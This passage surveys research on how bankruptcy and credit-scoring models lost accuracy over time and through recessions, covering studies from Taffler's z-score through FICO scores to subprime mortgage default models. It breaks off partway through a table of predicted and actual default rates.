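| Scores calculated in | Companies flagged | Failures | Failures missed | Failure rate, flagged companies | Failure rate, all companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1979–83 | 21% | 66 | 2 | 4.9% | 1.0% |
| 1984–88 | 23% | 21 | 0 | 1.8% | 0.4% |
| 1989–93 | 27% | 59 | 2 | 4.5% | 1.3% |
| 1994–98 | 26% | 37 | 1 | 2.7% | 0.7% |
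| 1999–2003 | 37% | 44 | 8 | 2.2% | 1.0% |

The overall failure rate was the same in the first and last periods, so a riskier economy cannot explain the extra flags. Healthy companies had come to look more like companies that failed in the 1970s. A flagged company was almost five times as likely to fail as the average company in 1979–83, but only about twice as likely in 1999–2003.

Agarwal and Taffler attribute the decline mainly to false alarms rather than missed failures, but their yearly figures show that both error rates rose, as they had with Altman's formula in the United States. The score missed five of 183 failures (3%) up to the 1998 group, but eight of the last 44 (18%). The numbers are small, and four of the eight misses came from the 2001 scores, but the increase suggests that the formula had become worse at ranking companies and was also flagging too many of them.

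### What the false alarms cost

The score was negative 6,733 times over the whole period, and the company failed within a year in only 3.2% of those cases. That is well above the 0.9% base rate, but the other 6,519 readings were false alarms. By overall accuracy the score looks useless, because it classed 74.6% of cases correctly, compared with 85.3% for a rule that flagged every loss-making company and 99.1% for calling every company healthy.

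The comparison changes once a missed failure costs more than a false alarm. Let R be the cost of a missed failure divided by the cost of a false alarm, and count total costs in false alarms. Then, for the 25 years:

- calling every company healthy costs 227 × R;
- flagging every loss-maker costs 3,689 + 85 × R;
- flagging every negative score costs 6,519 + 13 × R.

Taffler's score costs less than calling every company healthy when R, the cost of a missed failure divided by the cost of a false alarm, exceeds about 30, because the score avoids 214 missed failures but adds 6,519 false alarms. When R is between 26 and about 39, however, the loss rule costs less than either. The score beats both alternatives only when R is about 40 or more, which is the threshold that Agarwal and Taffler report.

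This assumes that the cut-off stays at zero whatever the costs, which makes little sense. A lender who loses little from a failure should flag only the worst companies. A discriminant score like Taffler's roughly measures the logarithm of how much more common a company's ratios are among solvent firms than among failed ones. If a share p of companies fails, the odds of failure for a company with score z are therefore p / (1 − p) × e^−z. By Hand's cost rule, flagging pays when those odds exceed 1/R, which puts the best cut-off at

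z* = ln( R × p / (1 − p) )

If the probability of failure (p) is 0.9%, the best cut-off is −1.72 when a missed failure costs 20 times as much as a false alarm (R = 20), and −1.03 when it costs 40 times as much. Zero is the best cut-off only if a missed failure costs about 112 times as much.

The next table gives the cost per 1,000 companies scored, counting one false alarm as 1. The adjusted cut-off uses the error rates that Agarwal and Taffler measured at each value of z*. The last column follows from their failure counts for the worst fifth of negative scores, about 5% of all companies.

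| R | Call all healthy | Flag loss-makers | Flag scores below zero | Flag scores below z* | Flag the worst fifth of negative scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 177 | 210 | 264 | 191 | 151 |
| 30 | 265 | 243 | 269 | 226 | 202 |
| 40 | 353 | 276 | 274 | 246 | 253 |
| 60 | 530 | 342 | 284 | 266 | 355 |

With an adjusted cut-off, the score always beats the loss rule, as Agarwal and Taffler found, but when R is 20 it still loses narrowly to calling every company healthy. The formula for z* assumes that the score measures the odds of failure accurately, but the score exaggerates the risk at the bottom of the scale. According to the score, every company below −1.72 had at least a 4.8% chance of failing, yet only about 4.3% of them failed. Flagging only the worst fifth of negative scores gives about 13 false alarms for each failure caught, so this stricter cut-off beats calling every company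 healthy once R exceeds about 13. A lender could have ranked the companies this way each year but could not have known in advance how many failures the worst fifth would contain.

The row that applies depends on the loan. In a later study, Agarwal and Taffler assumed that a lender loses 40% of the loan when a borrower fails and charges its best customers a margin of 0.3%. R is then about 133, and the zero cut-off is nearly right. But the companies the score flags are not a bank's best customers. If they would pay a margin of 2%, R falls to 20, and most of the false alarms cost more than the failures they help to avoid.

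### Why healthy companies came to look unhealthy

Agarwal and Taffler suggest several causes but don't measure how much each contributed. The London market had lost industrial companies and gained service companies. The share of companies making a loss doubled between 1997 and 2002. Companies were also using new financial instruments. The ratios had more extreme values, a sign that companies' finances had become less alike.

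The invented retailer shows how a change in the mix of industries could raise the number of companies flagged. It has the same profit, assets and total liabilities as the manufacturer, but it sells for cash, keeps little money on hand and owes its suppliers a lot. Those habits are normal in retailing, but Taffler's industrial formula treats them as signs of trouble. As service and retail companies made up more of the market, more sound companies would score below zero even if none of them changed. Because the formula has no input for industry, a change in the mix looks like a change in the meaning of the score. If Taffler's industrial companies had changed too, the growth of services would explain only part of the rise in flags, and the study does not separate the two groups.

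The increase in losses best fits the rise in flagged companies between 1997 and 2002, when the share of loss-makers rose from 12% to 26% and the share of flagged companies rose from 26% to 42%. It does not account for the longer rise from 1982 to 2002. Over that period the share of loss-makers rose only from 21.5% to 25.7%, while the share of flagged companies rose from 25.5% to 41.6%. At least 16% of companies in 2002 therefore had a negative score despite making a profit, compared with at least 4% in 1982. Either profits had become thinner or balance sheets had changed.

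Changes in the law and in accounting rules seem to have mattered less. *Some New Models for Financial Distress Prediction in the UK* (Christidis and Gregory, 2010) lists financial deregulation, a wave of takeovers and buy-outs, and the insolvency legislation of 1986 among the changes that could make older British models unreliable. But the score still flagged 57 of 59 failures in 1989–93, after all of these changes had begun. Agarwal and Taffler also used databases that put accounts on a standard basis, which should reduce the effect of new accounting standards.

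They concluded that the score was "no longer satisfactory in application" and that analysts should rebuild it on recent data with better-chosen ratios, since new weights alone had not helped Altman's model. That conclusion is hard to dispute for a fixed cut-off at zero. A lender could have limited the number of alarms by flagging a fixed share of companies each year, but that would not have caught the failures the score had begun to miss.

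### The published version and later tests

The yearly counts come from a 2005 working paper. *Twenty-five years of the Taffler z-score model* (Agarwal and Taffler, 2007), the journal version, uses a slightly different sample. According to Christidis and Gregory, the article covers 232 failures and 27,011 observations of surviving companies, compared with 227 and 25,461 in the working paper. Its abstract reports "clear predictive ability" but omits the earlier statement that performance had weakened in the most recent period. The article still includes the warning, since Christidis and Gregory cite it for the sharp rise in at-risk companies after 1997.

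Until the late 1990s the score compared well with newer methods. *Comparing the performance of market-based and accounting-based bankruptcy prediction models* (Agarwal and Taffler, 2006) tested it on 103 failures between 1985 and 2001 against two models based on share prices. These models treat a company's shares as an option on its assets, and use the value and volatility of the shares to estimate the chance that the assets will be worth less than the debts in a year's time. Taffler's score had an AUC of about 0.89, slightly higher than either model's. The fifth of companies it ranked as riskiest contained 89% of the failures.

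Bauer (2012), in *Bankruptcy Risk Prediction and Pricing*, extended the test to 2010 and found a much weaker result. On 202 failures among companies on London's main market, the score's AUC was 0.81, against 0.87 for a share-price model and about 0.89 for models that combined accounts with market data. A company's market value alone reached 0.80. When Bauer ended the test at 2000, the gap between the score and the share-price model was not statistically significant, so most of the decline came after 2000. Bauer and Agarwal (2014), in *Are hazard models superior to traditional bankruptcy prediction approaches?*, confirmed that the combined models performed better on data from 1979 to 2009.

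Bauer also converted the scores to probabilities of failure. These averaged 26.3%, while 0.91% of companies failed. Most of that gap was there from the start, because Taffler, like Altman, built the formula on a sample in which half of the companies had failed.

Charalambakis, Espenlaub and Garrett (2009) tested the score's four individual ratios in a preliminary draft, *Assessing the probability of financial distress of UK firms*. They fitted a hazard model to 3,459 listed companies from 1980 to 2006, of which 310 failed. The profit ratio and the ratio of current liabilities to assets still predicted failure, but the other two did not. The complete score predicted failure when used alone, but added nothing once the model included a company's size, recent share returns and their volatility.

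Jackson and Wood, in *The performance of insolvency prediction and credit risk models in the UK*, re-estimated the weights of Taffler's four ratios on scores from 2000–05, a repair that Agarwal and Taffler had warned would not be enough. They tested the new weights on 2006–09, a period that included the financial crisis and followed Britain's adoption of international accounting standards in 2005. The AUC was only 0.65, compared with 0.81 for company size alone and 0.82 to 0.84 for the share-price models.

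The crisis and the new standards do not fully explain that result. Jackson and Wood also split their data at random 10,000 times, so that the fitting and testing companies came from the same mix of years, and the average AUC barely changed. If the problem had been a shift between the two periods, mixing the years should have raised the AUC. The four ratios apparently carried little information about failure throughout the decade. Jackson and Wood add that accounts are already out of date when they are published, which matters more when conditions change quickly, and that share prices do not have this delay.

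## Consumer and business credit scores through recessions

Taffler's score and the American bankruptcy formulas lost accuracy over decades as companies changed. A recession reduces accuracy faster, because default rates can double within a year while the mix of borrowers barely changes. A score can then be wrong about how many borrowers will default, which borrowers are riskier, or both. The clearest evidence comes from consumer scorecards and scores for small companies, because lenders apply them to so many borrowers that one bad year produces thousands of defaults.

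### Two scorecards fitted a year apart

In an early British study, *The degradation of the scorecard over the business cycle*, Crook, Hamilton and Thomas (1992) compared repayment in 1989 with repayment in 1990, the year the economy fell into recession. They used discriminant analysis on 26,043 applicants for a bank's credit card to fit a separate model to each year. The variables that helped to predict default were broadly similar in the two years, with some differences. The researchers then applied both models to 17,084 other applicants and counted those whom one model would accept and the other would refuse.

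Two credit models built at different times can disagree about whom to refuse because the general default rate has risen, which makes the later model refuse more people, or because the coefficients have changed, which makes it refuse different people. To separate the two effects, Crook, Hamilton and Thomas adjusted the overall default rates assumed in the models until both refused the same share of applicants.

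For example, suppose the first model rejects 200 of 1,000 applicants and the second rejects 300. If the second rejects the same 200 plus the next 100 in the ranking, the two models agree once both are set to reject 200. But if each model then still rejects 30 people whom the other accepts, the models rank those 60 applicants differently, and adjusting the constant cannot change the ranking.

After Crook, Hamilton and Thomas equalised the refusal rates, the two models still disagreed about some applicants, so the change from 1989 to 1990 was more than a base-rate shift. This doesn't prove that the recession altered who was risky, because two models fitted to different outcomes will disagree a little by chance, mostly about applicants near the cut-off. The number of disagreements also doesn't show which model ranked people better.

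### British credit cards before and after 2008

The 2007–2009 financial crisis allowed a larger test. Leow and Crook (2013; later version published in a journal in 2016), in *Investigating the Stability of Survival Model Parameter Estimates for Probability of Default*, used a random sample of almost 538,000 credit card accounts from a major British bank, opened between 2002 and 2010 and tracked monthly until March 2011. They used a survival model, the monthly equivalent of the hazard model that Beaver and colleagues fitted to company failures. It can account for monthly changes in factors such as the card balance or the unemployment rate.

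Leow and Crook fitted the model separately to accounts opened and observed in 2002–07 and to accounts opened from 2008 onwards. The table gives some of the coefficients. A positive coefficient means a higher risk of default, and the economic variables measure changes over twelve months.

| Characteristic | Before the crisis | During the crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Share of months in arrears | 2.25 | 2.10 |
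| Share of credit limit used | 3.70 | 4.29 |
| Income (logarithm) | −0.42 | −0.08 |
| Highest age group, compared with the lowest | −0.42 | −0.68 |
| Unemployment rate | −0.32 | −0.02 (not significant) |
| Average earnings | −0.29 | −0.03 (not significant) |
| Share prices (logarithm) | 3.86 | −0.32 |

A Chow test rejected the hypothesis that the coefficients were the same in both periods. But with half a million accounts, the test will detect even a small difference, so the sizes of the changes matter more.

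Borrowers' past handling of the card predicted default in almost the same way before and during the crisis. Leow and Crook also call the data from the application form fairly stable, but the coefficient on income shrank by four-fifths. In a year with flat prices and wages, doubling a borrower's income lowered the odds of default by 25% in the earlier model and 6% in the later one. Scorecards for new applicants depend on application data because these applicants have no record with the card yet.

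The economic variables were the least stable, and some had the wrong sign in the pre-crisis model, which predicted fewer defaults when unemployment rose and more when share prices rose. Leow and Crook learned from industry contacts that British credit cards had gone through their own bust two to three years before the crisis, while the wider economy was doing well, so the model had associated those defaults with a healthy economy.

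Leow and Crook then asked whether changes in borrowers or in the economy had affected default risk more. They fitted one model to accounts opened in 2002–04 and another to accounts opened in 2008–10, leaving out how borrowers used their cards, and recalculated the predictions after swapping either the borrowers or the economic conditions. The first model predicted lower risk for the 2008–10 borrowers than for the 2002–04 borrowers in the same economy, as expected after banks had tightened their standards. Moving the 2002–04 borrowers into the 2008–11 economy made the predicted risk much higher for some and lower for others.

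Overall, changing the economy affected the predictions more than changing the borrowers. But under the second model, a better economy raised the predicted risk of the 2008–10 borrowers. Leow and Crook suggest that these borrowers were creditworthy enough to benefit little from a better economy. A simpler explanation would be that the economic coefficients are unreliable. The whole comparison depends on those coefficients, because nobody could observe the 2002–04 borrowers starting out in 2008.

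### The default rate behind a US credit score

American lenders mostly buy general-purpose scores that specialist companies calculate from people's credit files. The best known, from FICO, run from 300 to 850. VantageScore, a competitor that the three big US credit bureaus set up, used a scale of 501 to 990 at the time of the crisis. Each score corresponds to the default rate among borrowers with that score in the period used to build or check the scoring model, and those rates changed a lot in the crisis.

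VantageScore's *Credit Score Stability in a Changing Risk Environment* (2009) compares four overlapping two-year periods. The company built the score on 15 million consumers from 2003–05 and counted a borrower as in default once a payment was 90 days late. For new home loans, the default rate at a score of 750 rose from 0.4% in June 2003–June 2005 to 2.4% in June 2006–June 2008. Defaults on new credit cards rose by only about 25%, and by a similar proportion at every score. Without home loans, the 2006–08 figures looked much like those of earlier years.

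According to Jennings, then FICO's chief research officer, in *Credit Scores Aren't Broken, But Are Being Enhanced With New Analytics*, a 2% default rate corresponded to a FICO score of about 650–670 in 2005–06 and about 710–720 in 2007–08. A lender that had set its cut-off at 660 to keep defaults near 2% therefore needed to raise it by 50 to 60 points within two years.

The distribution of scores showed little sign of this. FICO (2011) found that it stayed relatively stable nationally from 2005 to 2011, although an estimated 2.8 million more people ended up with scores between 550 and 649. A lender checking only whether its applicants' scores had moved would have seen a fairly normal population, because most of the change was in the risk associated with each score.

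VantageScore's figures for credit cards up to mid-2008 show close to a pure base-rate shift, which a new constant in the model can correct. One new constant would not be enough for credit as a whole, because the odds of default at the same score rose about sixfold for home loans and by a quarter for cards. American Banker's *New Study Tests Traditional Thoughts on FICO Scores* gives a similar result from FICO's data. Card accounts were more than three times as likely as mortgages to fall 90 days behind in 2005, but only 1.6 times as likely in 2008–09.

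### Does the order hold?

The companies that sell credit scores reply that they promise to rank borrowers by risk, not to predict a particular default rate. A FICO (2019) brief, answering a claim that a decade of growth had inflated scores, said that people who score 660 on a given date should default less often than people who score 620 that day, but that the default rate at either score can change. Unemployment, house prices and lenders' standards all affect repayment, and none of them appears in a credit file. Becker and Umlauf make the same argument for the credit bureau TransUnion in *Addressing an Apparent Contradiction in Credit Scores*. In American Banker's *Borrower Behavior Shifts Impact Credit Score Values*, a FICO director went further, saying that the scores "will always rank order risk across consumers, markets and products".

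To test whether its score still ranked borrowers by risk, VantageScore checked that the default rate rose with each step down the scale. This held even for home loans in California, where the default rate had risen by more than 900%. But this is a weak test, because a score can pass it while losing much of its ability to separate borrowers who default from those who don't.

| Score band | Default rate, calm year | Default rate, recession |
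|---|---|---|
| High | 1% | 4% |
| Middle | 4% | 8% |
| Low | 16% | 20% |
| AUC | 0.756 | 0.687 |

The score bands stay in the right order, but the AUC drops by 0.07 because the default rate quadruples among high scorers and rises by only a quarter among low scorers. In VantageScore's own figures, the curve linking scores to default rates also became slightly flatter, mainly among borrowers with good scores.

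Better evidence comes from measures of how well a score separates defaulters from other borrowers. FICO uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (K-S) statistic, which is the largest gap, at any score, between the share of defaulters and the share of other borrowers who fall below that score. The K-S for FICO Score 8 was very stable for more than six years up to 2019 and slightly higher than it had been ten years earlier, so the score ranked borrowers slightly less well around the recession. These figures cover existing accounts, which are easier to rank than new applicants because the lender's own payment records are already in the file.

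In a second test, FICO applied Score 9, which it had built on data from the calm years 2011–13, to mortgages taken out around 2006–08. The lowest-scoring 30% of accounts contained about 62% of the bad loans. Score 8, which FICO had built on data from the same period as the mortgages, did almost exactly as well. Score 9's ability to rank borrowers therefore carried over from a calm period to a much worse one. However, the outcome data end in April 2008, well before unemployment peaked.

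All of these tests come from companies that sell the scores. Albanesi and Vamossy (2024), in *Credit Scores*, note how little other evidence exists. They compared a widely used score with a machine-learning model of default and found that the score misclassified many borrowers, especially those with low scores. This finding concerns the score's general quality and neither supports nor undermines the claim that the ranking of borrowers holds through recessions.

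The available evidence suggests that the ranking of US consumers by risk mostly held among borrowers with the same kind of loan. The FICO director's claim about "products" is harder to defend, because the gap in risk between a mortgage applicant and a card applicant was much smaller in 2009 than in 2005.

The defence also leaves the lender to work out the default rate behind each score, because Hand's cut-off rule, interest rates and provisions for losses all depend on the probability of default. Becker and Umlauf accept this and warn that a lender with one cut-off for the whole economic cycle will at times be too aggressive or too conservative. They report that many of their customers recheck the default rate behind each score at least once a year. An annual check can still come late, because it takes a long time to see which borrowers default. For example, VantageScore's report with figures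 up to June 2008 appeared in July 2009, a month after the recession had ended.

### Scores for British companies

Scores for companies kept their rank order less well. *Impacts of economic turbulence on Commercial Bureau Scores* (Orton, 2009), by a consultant at the credit bureau Experian, tracked Experian's scores for British limited companies. Orton expected two kinds of change. In a "class migration", a form of covariate shift, companies move into riskier groups but each group keeps its failure rate. In an "alignment shift", the failure rate of each group changes. Orton hoped to sort variables by how they would react to a downturn, to build steadier scorecards.

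The table shows how the Gini coefficient changed.

| Companies | 2005 to June 2008 | June to October 2008 | 2005 to October 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-ups | −8.0% | −17.6% | −24.1% |
| Young companies | −6.7% | −0.4% | −7.1% |
| Established companies | −8.3% | −1.8% | −9.9% |
| Very large established companies | −25.5% | −5.0% | −29.3% |

Only the start-ups show the pattern expected when a recession damages a score, with most of the loss occurring in four months. For the other groups, most of the decline came before June 2008, after years in which British insolvencies were unusually rare. The number of active limited companies had grown by 30% in five years, so the population was changing even though the economy was calm. The figure for very large companies is probably imprecise because few of them fail.

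The individual variables did not behave as Orton had predicted. Measures based on company accounts had hardly moved by October 2008, because accounts appear long after the events they describe. Records of how late companies paid their suppliers should have reacted sooner, but only a small share of companies moved into worse groups, while the failure rate within each group changed a lot. Orton concluded that there was not yet a case for choosing variables because they seemed stable, and recommended monitoring models closely and rebuilding them regularly instead. The study covers only the first months of the recession, so it can't show how much the ranking of companies by risk worsened or whether it recovered.

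### Bank ratings that improved in bad times

Two studies of banks' own ratings of companies found that lenders judge borrowers better in recessions than in good times, even though conditions are less familiar. *Bad Times, Good Credit* (Becker, Bos and Roszbach, 2019) used the records of one of Sweden's four largest banks from 2004 to 2012, a period that included a steep recession in 2008–09 and a milder one from 2011. Loan officers rated 16,702 companies on a 21-step scale, using accounts, a credit bureau's score and their own knowledge of the company.

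To measure how well ratings ranked companies by default risk, Becker and colleagues set aside the worst-rated companies, which were usually about to default, and divided the rest into a stronger and a weaker half. They then divided the weaker half's default rate by the rate for both halves together. This ratio is 1 if the ratings carry no information and 2 if every default falls in the weaker half. It doesn't rise merely because defaults become more common everywhere.

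The ratio averaged 1.42 in expansions and 1.60 in recessions, meaning that weaker companies defaulted about 2.5 times as often as stronger ones in good times and four times as often in bad times. The credit bureau's score also improved in recessions, from 1.44 to 1.53. In a regression that controlled for companies' accounts and loan terms, a rating three steps worse went with a 24% higher risk of default in normal times and 32% higher in a recession. With the fullest set of controls, though, the difference between good and bad times was no longer statistically significant.

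*Bank Information Production Over the Business Cycle* (Howes and Weitzner, 2025) reached a similar result with confidential Federal Reserve data on US corporate loans of at least $1 million. Large banks must report their own estimate of each borrower's probability of default. Howes and Weitzner took loans made between late 2014 and 2021, checked which borrowers defaulted within two years, and compared periods when unemployment in the borrower's county was above its median with periods when it was below.

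| New loans made when | AUC of the bank's estimates |
|---|---|
| Local unemployment was high | 0.724 |
| Local unemployment was low | 0.681 |
| Local house prices were rising slowly or falling | 0.744 |
| Local house prices were rising fast | 0.655 |

The banks' estimated default probabilities averaged 1.63%, but 1.13% of the loans defaulted, so the estimates were too high overall even where they ranked borrowers well.

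The two studies disagree about the cause. Howes and Weitzner argue that banks investigate more carefully when a mistake would cost more. The gain in bad times was concentrated in new loans, large loans and loans with high expected losses. The AUC for the largest quarter of loans exceeded that for the smallest quarter by 0.010 when unemployment was low and by 0.109 when it was high. Rising house prices would have the opposite effect, because a bank that expects to recover its money from the collateral has less reason to study the borrower.

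Becker and colleagues doubt that extra effort by loan officers explains the Swedish result. The bank reviewed its clients about as often in recessions as in expansions, and the bureau's score, which a formula produces, also improved. They argue that recessions make weak companies easier to identify. Extra care by loan officers could still be part of the explanation, because the bureau's score improved only about half as much as the bank's ratings, and the number of reviews doesn't measure how thorough each one was.

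Swedish loan officers had to review each client every year, and the American banks made a new estimate for each new loan, so neither study followed a fixed model. The results therefore don't contradict Orton's finding that fixed scorecards for companies got worse. They also cover a limited range of clients and recessions. The Swedish bank's clients were unusually loyal, with only 3.1% leaving in nine years, and the only national recession in the American data was the short one of 2020, when government relief held defaults down.

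Howes and Weitzner found that economic conditions when a bank made a loan had a lasting effect on how well it could rank that loan later. Banks' rankings had a lifetime AUC of 0.768 for loans made when unemployment was low, compared with 0.806 for loans made when it was high. The weaker ranking of loans made in booms is the more worrying result for lenders because banks also lend more in good times, so the loans they have ranked least well are a large part of what they hold when a recession arrives.

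### Adding the economy to the scorecard

If a recession mostly changes default rates and leaves the ranking of borrowers by risk intact, lenders can correct for it by letting predicted default rates vary with the economy. Jennings describes one method that leaves the scorecard unchanged. The lender estimates how the default rate at each score has varied with economic conditions, chooses an economic forecast, and adjusts its cut-off score to match. Zhang and Thomas, in *The impact of introducing economic variables into credit scorecards*, add the economic variables to the scorecard itself.

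They start from Bayes' theorem, this time with the odds of being a good borrower (G) on top and a bad one (B) underneath, so that a higher score means lower risk:

score = ln( P(G) / P(B) ) + ln( P(x | G) / P(x | B) )

They call the first term the population odds and the second, which depends on the borrower's characteristics x, the weight of evidence. An ordinary scorecard fixes both terms when the lender builds it. Zhang and Thomas replace the fixed first term with a weighted sum of economic variables, a₁e₁(t) + … + aₙeₙ(t), which changes with the date t. They then test separately whether the second term also needs to change.

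Zhang and Thomas studied invoice discounting, in which a bank lends to a small company against its customers' unpaid invoices. A major bank's scorecard for this business, built in good years, still ranked companies well during the financial crisis but predicted far too few defaults. Zhang and Thomas had monthly records from July 2003 to December 2009 for 5,826 companies, 1,184 of which defaulted. They counted a record as bad if the company defaulted within the next twelve months, so one default can produce up to twelve bad records.

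They fitted the models to records up to June 2008 from two-thirds of the companies and tested them on the other third over the same period. They used records from July to December 2008 as the out-of-time test. The first model used 20 characteristics, such as the age of the account, the share of the invoices owed by the five biggest customers, and how much of the available loan the company was using. It reproduced the bank's problem. Its Gini coefficient was 0.62 on the fitting data and 0.60 out of time, but it predicted 605 bad records in the later period when there were actually 1,409.

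Zhang and Thomas next tried seven economic variables. Most moved together (the correlation between GDP growth and unemployment was −0.93), so a model that used them all could not have separated their effects. They settled on two versions, one with GDP growth alone and one with both an index of business confidence and the level of share prices. The coefficient on GDP growth was −0.29. If growth falls from 3% to zero, the odds of default are multiplied by e^0.87, or about 2.4, and a company's risk of default rises from 5% to 11%.

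Finally, they multiplied the economic variables by company characteristics so that the economy could affect some companies more than others. These interaction terms let the weight of evidence change over time.

| Scorecard | Gini, same years | Gini, July–December 2008 | Predicted bad records (actual: 1,409) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company characteristics only | 0.63 | 0.60 | 605 |
| With GDP growth | 0.63 | 0.59 | 1,321 |
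| With business confidence and share prices | 0.63 | 0.59 | 1,306 |
| With confidence, share prices and interactions | 0.63 | 0.57 | 1,383 |
| With GDP interactions | 0.63 | 0.54 | 1,309 |

One economic variable removed almost 90% of the shortfall. The Gini coefficient hardly changed because, on any given date, GDP growth adds the same amount to every company's score and so does not change their order. The interaction terms did not worsen the ranking in the years used for fitting but did in the later period, a typical sign of overfitting. Most of the interaction terms in Leow and Crook's card models were not statistically significant. In both cases there seems to have been enough data to estimate how a downturn affects borrowers on average, but not to identify which borrowers it affects most.

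### Many loans, few recessions

Zhang and Thomas's test was easier than a real forecast would have been. A record from June 2008 counts as bad if the company defaulted by June 2009, so the fitting data already included defaults from the worst months of the recession. A bank building the same scorecard in July 2008 could not have known about those defaults. Some companies that defaulted in early 2009 would also have contributed records to both the fitting data and the out-of-time test.

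A larger difficulty is that the data cover so little economic history. Zhang and Thomas had 137,271 usable monthly records, but every company faced the same GDP growth in the same month, and the fitting period covered only 20 quarters. The coefficient on GDP growth depends on those 20 values, and mostly on the few at the end. The usual significance tests treat each record as separate evidence, so they make the coefficient look far more certain than it is. Zhang and Thomas acknowledge that they had no data on the rest of the economic cycle. They write that whether such a scorecard works in conditions outside its data depends on what the builder assumes about default rates under extreme stress.

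In Leow and Crook's pre-crisis model, the coefficient on unemployment was −0.32, so a two-point rise in the unemployment rate would, by itself, have cut the predicted odds of default almost in half. A bank that relied on this model in 2008 would have been better off with one that had no economic variables.

Even with correct signs, a short history cannot separate a worsening economy from worsening loans. Breeden (2016), in *Incorporating lifecycle and environment in loan-level forecasts and stress tests*, explains why. Default risk depends on a loan's age a, its vintage v and the calendar date t, and the log-odds of default are roughly the sum of a function of each:

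log-odds = F(a) + G(v) + H(t)

The date t equals a loan's vintage v plus its age a. Adding any linear trend βt to the economic part H, while subtracting βa from the age part F and βv from the vintage part G, therefore leaves every fitted value unchanged. We can't tell from the data alone whether defaults rose because the economy was getting worse or because lenders were approving weaker borrowers each year. The two explanations give different forecasts, though, because the economy may recover while loans to weaker borrowers remain risky.

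Breeden adds an assumption from outside the loan data, that H has no long-run trend. He fits H to variables such as unemployment and house prices over the years for which he has loans. He then uses the fitted relation to estimate H over several earlier decades, for which only the economic figures exist, and removes any trend so that the economy's effect averages out over many cycles. The result enters the scorecard as a fixed amount for each date and loan age. He reports that, on a small portfolio of US car loans, scores built this way predicted both order and level on later data with no measurable decline. He warns that the assumption is only a starting point and would be wrong if, for example, households had become permanently more indebted.

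Adding years of data improves credit scoring models only slowly because recessions are rare. The United States has had four since 1990, which had different causes and hurt different borrowers, and even a bank with ten million accounts has only those four to use from that period. Local data offer more variety because one county can be in a slump while another is growing, and Howes and Weitzner relied on such differences. But a local slump in a growing country is milder than a national one, so a coefficient estimated from it may understate the effect of house prices and employment falling everywhere at once.

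## Mortgage default models before and during the 2007–2009 crash

In the financial crisis, the default rate at a given credit score rose far more for home loans than for credit cards. Falling house prices explain part of the difference. Changes in how lenders chose borrowers before prices fell may explain another part. Economists have tested both explanations on American subprime mortgages, which went mainly to borrowers with recent credit problems. They have also studied the model the government used to check the safety of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies that own or guarantee a large share of US home loans.

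### Loans made to be sold

A bank that keeps a mortgage loses money if the borrower defaults. Securitization moves that risk to investors. The lender sells the loan, and an issuer pools it with thousands of others and sells investors bonds that pay out of the borrowers' repayments. *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2009 draft, later published in a journal) puts the share of new subprime loans that lenders securitized at about 30% in 1997 and almost 85% in 2006.

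Lenders can learn both hard and soft information about a borrower. Hard information is anything a buyer of the loan can check, such as a credit score, a tax return or the loan-to-value ratio (the loan's size as a share of the home's value). Soft information is what a loan officer can find out but cannot prove to someone else. For example, the officer may learn that the borrower's employer is about to cut jobs, or suspect that an appraiser has inflated the value of the house.

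Suppose 100 applicants have the same credit score and deposit. Eighty have a 5% chance of default and the other 20 have a 40% chance. A $500 interview reveals which group an applicant is in. A lender that keeps its loans interviews everyone and refuses the 20 risky applicants, so 5% of its borrowers default. If each risky loan would lose $10,000 on average, the interviews cost $50,000 and save $200,000.

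Now suppose the lender sells 80% of its loans, chosen at random. Buyers cannot verify the interviews, so they pay the same price whether or not the lender held any. The interviews still cost $50,000 but now save the lender only $40,000, on the loans it keeps. The lender stops interviewing and lends to all 100 applicants, and its default rate rises to 12%, although nothing in the borrowers' files has changed.

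Rajan and colleagues prove a general version of this result. A lender collects soft information when it expects to sell few of its loans and stops when it expects to sell most of them. The buyers in their model know that lenders have stopped and pay less for the loans, but a statistical model fitted to the older loans still predicts a 5% default rate.

For the model's builder, this is concept shift, but the same events would have been covariate shift if the records had included the interview results.

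### The Lucas critique

The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that a relation fitted to past data can fail when policy changes, because people change their behaviour in response. The standard example is inflation and unemployment. For years, higher inflation went with lower unemployment. But if a government raised inflation to create jobs, workers and firms would come to expect the inflation and build it into wages and prices, and the gain in jobs would disappear.

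Rajan and colleagues apply the same reasoning to default models. The coefficients on credit scores and deposits are estimated from loans made by lenders who also used soft information, so they stop being correct once lenders stop using it. A better statistical method cannot fix this, because the old loans contain no information about the new behaviour. Rajan and colleagues add that a longer history probably makes matters worse, since it mixes loans from periods when lenders behaved differently.

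Interest rates offer one way to check whether lenders used less soft information. If a lender sets rates partly on what its loan officers learn, borrowers with identical files will pay different rates. Rajan and colleagues measured the share of each year's variation in interest rates that credit scores and loan-to-value ratios alone could explain. This share was 3% for loans issued in 1997, 14% in 2000, 32% in 2003 and 50% in 2006. The range of rates at a given credit score also narrowed, about three times as fast for scores below 600 as for higher scores.

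Other changes could also have tied interest rates more closely to the loan file. Lenders were standardizing their contracts, and credit scores may have become more accurate for subprime borrowers. Rajan and colleagues controlled for standardization and still found that the range of interest rates at each credit score narrowed. They also point out that better credit scores would not make a model underpredict defaults. Cheaper funding could have led lenders to accept riskier borrowers, but that should have widened the range of rates at each score.

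### Six years of predictions from one model

Rajan and colleagues fitted a logit model to 267,511 securitized subprime loans for first-time home purchases, issued between 1997 and 2000. Lenders securitized about 35% of subprime loans on average in those years. The model predicted default within 24 months from the credit score, the loan-to-value ratio, the interest rate, the type of loan, whether it had a penalty for early repayment, and whether the borrower had fully documented income and assets. Every coefficient could differ between loans with full documentation and loans with little or none.

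In this model, a credit score 50 points higher cut the odds of default by about a third, and an interest rate one percentage point higher raised them by about a quarter. The loan-to-value ratio had little effect, and for low-documentation loans its coefficient was slightly negative, meaning that a smaller deposit predicted slightly lower odds of default. Rajan and colleagues suggest that lenders had examined such borrowers with particular care. If so, the coefficient reflected the lenders' caution and would be misleading once lenders became less careful.

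They then kept the coefficients fixed and predicted defaults on loans issued from 2001 to 2006, when lenders securitized about 70% of subprime loans. The predicted rates in the table are the actual rates minus the average errors.

| Loans issued in | Average credit score | Predicted default rate | Actual default rate | Error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 611 | 12.0% | 16.0% | 4.0 |
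| 2002 | 624 | 9.4% | 14.1% | 4.7 |
| 2003 | 637 | 6.9% | 11.9% | 5.0 |
| 2004 | 639 | 6.1% | 13.9% | 7.8 |
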